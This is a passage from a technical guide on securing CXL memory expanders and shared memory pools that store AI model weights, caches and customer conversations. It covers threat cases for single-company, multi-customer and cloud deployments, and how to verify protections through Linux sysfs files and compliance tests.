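| Processor encryption without integrity checks | Reading, for confidential virtual machines | Reading | Reading, for confidential virtual machines | Reading | Reading, except for repeated patterns |
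| Software encryption with codes and current versions | Reading, changes | Reading, changes | Reading, changes | Reading, changes | Reading, changes |
| Signed hashes of weights | Changes before the check | Changes before the check | Changes before the check | Changes before the check | Changes before the check |
| Keeping data in local memory | – | Reading, changes | Reading and changes by the fabric manager | Reading, changes | Attacks on the CXL link or card |
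| Erasing before reuse | Reading old data | Reading old data | Reading old data | – | Reading old data |
| Copies outside the pool | Permanent loss | Permanent loss | Permanent loss | Permanent loss | Permanent loss |

### An expander in one company's server

Suppose a company adds a 256 GB expander to a server that only it uses, with no other host and no fabric manager. The most likely threat is a compromised program on the server, followed by a faulty or malicious card. Physical attacks matter mainly if the server is in someone else's building.

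The company should take these steps, in order of value:

1. Give only the AI service access to the memory, using the operating system's permissions.
2. Buy a card that supports attestation and signed firmware, and test it for aliases before use.
3. Set the server to reject CXL.cache requests if it has only memory cards, which don't need them.
4. Copy weights to private memory and check their signed hashes there.
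5. Turn on the processor's memory encryption if it covers CXL, so that stolen modules reveal little.
6. Erase the card before selling it or moving it to another server.

IDE is a lower priority because the link is inside a server that the company already protects. It would be a higher priority if outside technicians could open the case. Encrypting every cache block in software also seems unnecessary, because an attacker who controlled the operating system could take the keys.

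With these measures, the company can reasonably store weights, caches and training state on the expander if it also saves checkpoints elsewhere. Someone who takes over the operating system could still read everything. A certified card could also start returning false data after passing its tests.

### A cache pool for many customers

In the second case, one operator runs 16 inference servers that share a switched memory pool. Customers send prompts but can't run programs on the servers. The most serious threat is a compromised server, because it could read or change every customer's conversations. A compromised fabric manager could do the same. An ordinary customer might learn about other customers through timing.

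Encryption with a key for each customer is therefore the most valuable protection, but only if each server has just some of the keys. If a service with 1,600 customers assigns 100 to each server, one compromised server exposes only those 100, but the operator can't always send requests to the least busy server. The operator could instead release keys for each request and limit how many each server can obtain, which would at least slow an attacker.

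Next come separate cache lookups for each customer, except for the operator's own standing instructions.

The fabric manager should run on its own machine and accept authenticated requests from only a few systems. Other management software needs the same protection. *How CXL Transforms Server Memory Infrastructure* (Godbole, Findley and colleagues, 2025) describes a database pool at Alibaba where a dedicated server manages the memory and other servers request it over the network. In such a design, an attacker who can forge requests to the dedicated server may not need to attack the fabric manager. *CMM-MP* leaves part of the management to the hosts. Each host reserves addresses for the whole pool, and a program on that host brings the host's assigned segments into use. Unless the device enforces the same assignments, an attacker who controls one host could bring another host's segments into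 use.

The operator should then protect the weights with signed hashes and, where the device allows it, give inference servers read-only access. IDE in containment mode is worth using on cables that leave a locked rack, although the switch can still read any data the servers haven't encrypted. The service also needs enough spare GPU capacity to recompute caches gradually if the pool fails.

Some pools let GPUs bypass the processor. Godbole and colleagues describe an XConn switch that gives ordinary PCIe GPUs direct access to CXL memory. The GPUs would then have to decrypt and check the blocks themselves, so they would need the customers' keys.

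This pool can store customers' conversations if encryption is fast enough to make reloading them worthwhile. If it isn't, the operator should use the pool only for less sensitive cached data, such as its standing instructions. Even with encryption, a compromised server can read the conversations it is handling, and customers have to trust the operator, which controls the keys.

### A cloud pool for tenants who trust nobody

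In the third case, tenants rent whole servers or confidential virtual machines and distrust both their neighbours and the cloud operator. All five attackers matter, and a hostile tenant may control a server's operating system from the start.

A tenant should begin with a confidential virtual machine in local memory and a GPU that also supports confidential computing. The model's owner releases its key only after checking attestation from both. The virtual machine can then use the pool as untrusted storage for data that the virtual machine itself encrypts and checks.

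The cloud operator can reduce the risk further by giving each tenant a separate, directly attached device. TSP would help with such a device if the processor, card and software all supported it. Godbole and colleagues report that Montage was shipping a CXL 3.1 memory controller with IDE and TSP in October 2025, but the controller is only one part of the system.

TSP doesn't cover shared memory, but tenants can still share a model whose weights anyone may download. The weights don't need to stay secret, so each tenant can copy them from the pool and check the developer's signature. A private model is harder to share safely because any tenant with the key could steal it.

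Tenants shouldn't store unencrypted private weights or conversations in this pool. Even with encryption, the operator can withhold tenants' data and observe when and how much they read. Someone with physical access might also forge attestation, as the TEE.fail attack showed. A model owner who can't accept that risk needs hardware that it physically controls.

### How an operator can verify the settings

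An operator needs to confirm that protections are running, since a device may support a feature without using it. For attestation, the operator should save the device's certificate, the random number sent to the device, the signed measurements and the values they were compared with. Without the random number, someone reviewing the record later can't tell whether the device's response was fresh. The operator should repeat attestation after every reset or firmware update.

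In the Linux kernel documentation, *sysfs bus cxl* describes the files for CXL, and *sysfs devices pci host bridge* describes the file for PCIe encryption.

| File | What it shows | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| `locked` | Whether a decoder's settings are locked | The lock can end when the device resets |
| `decoders_committed` | How many decoders are active | Firmware or an earlier kernel may have activated some |
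| `security/state` | Whether an erase is running | Other states, such as "frozen", apply only to persistent memory |
| `available_secure_streams` | How many more PCIe IDE streams the host can set up | It doesn't show whether CXL.mem is encrypted |

An attacker who controls the operating system can falsify these results. They are useful to an operator checking its own healthy servers, but not to a tenant who distrusts the operator.

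Linux also can't confirm every protection. The kernel's *Compute Express Link Subsystem Maturity Map* marks TSP and CXL IDE as outside the kernel's scope or not needing its support. An operator may therefore need the manufacturer's tools to read a device's IDE status and error registers. The map rates erasure as mature, but lists dynamic capacity and sharing between hosts as known gaps.

Linux support for PCIe devices is better but incomplete. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) outlines the work in four phases, with link encryption first and device attestation last. An encrypted PCIe link therefore does not prove that Linux has checked the device's firmware measurements.

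Bueso (2023) gives four steps for erasing a whole memory device: disable the device, start the erase, wait for it to finish, and enable the device again. Intel's *cxl-wait-sanitize* (2026) documents the command for the third step and states that erasing can take several seconds. If the `security/sanitize` file is missing, the hardware doesn't support the operation. An operator could also test the erase by writing a known pattern beforehand and confirming afterwards that it is gone.

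Compliance tests can show whether a device follows the standard. One of the CXL Consortium's tests for TSP clears an encryption key and checks that the old data is unreadable, even after the device creates a new key. An IDE test changes the link's keys during traffic and checks that no transaction fails.

An operator should ask for detailed results, because the steps in two of the published encryption tests require the data to match a known pattern, while the pass criteria require it not to match. A card could also pass the TSP tests but lack the access controls a particular deployment needs, and its result wouldn't apply to a switched pool.
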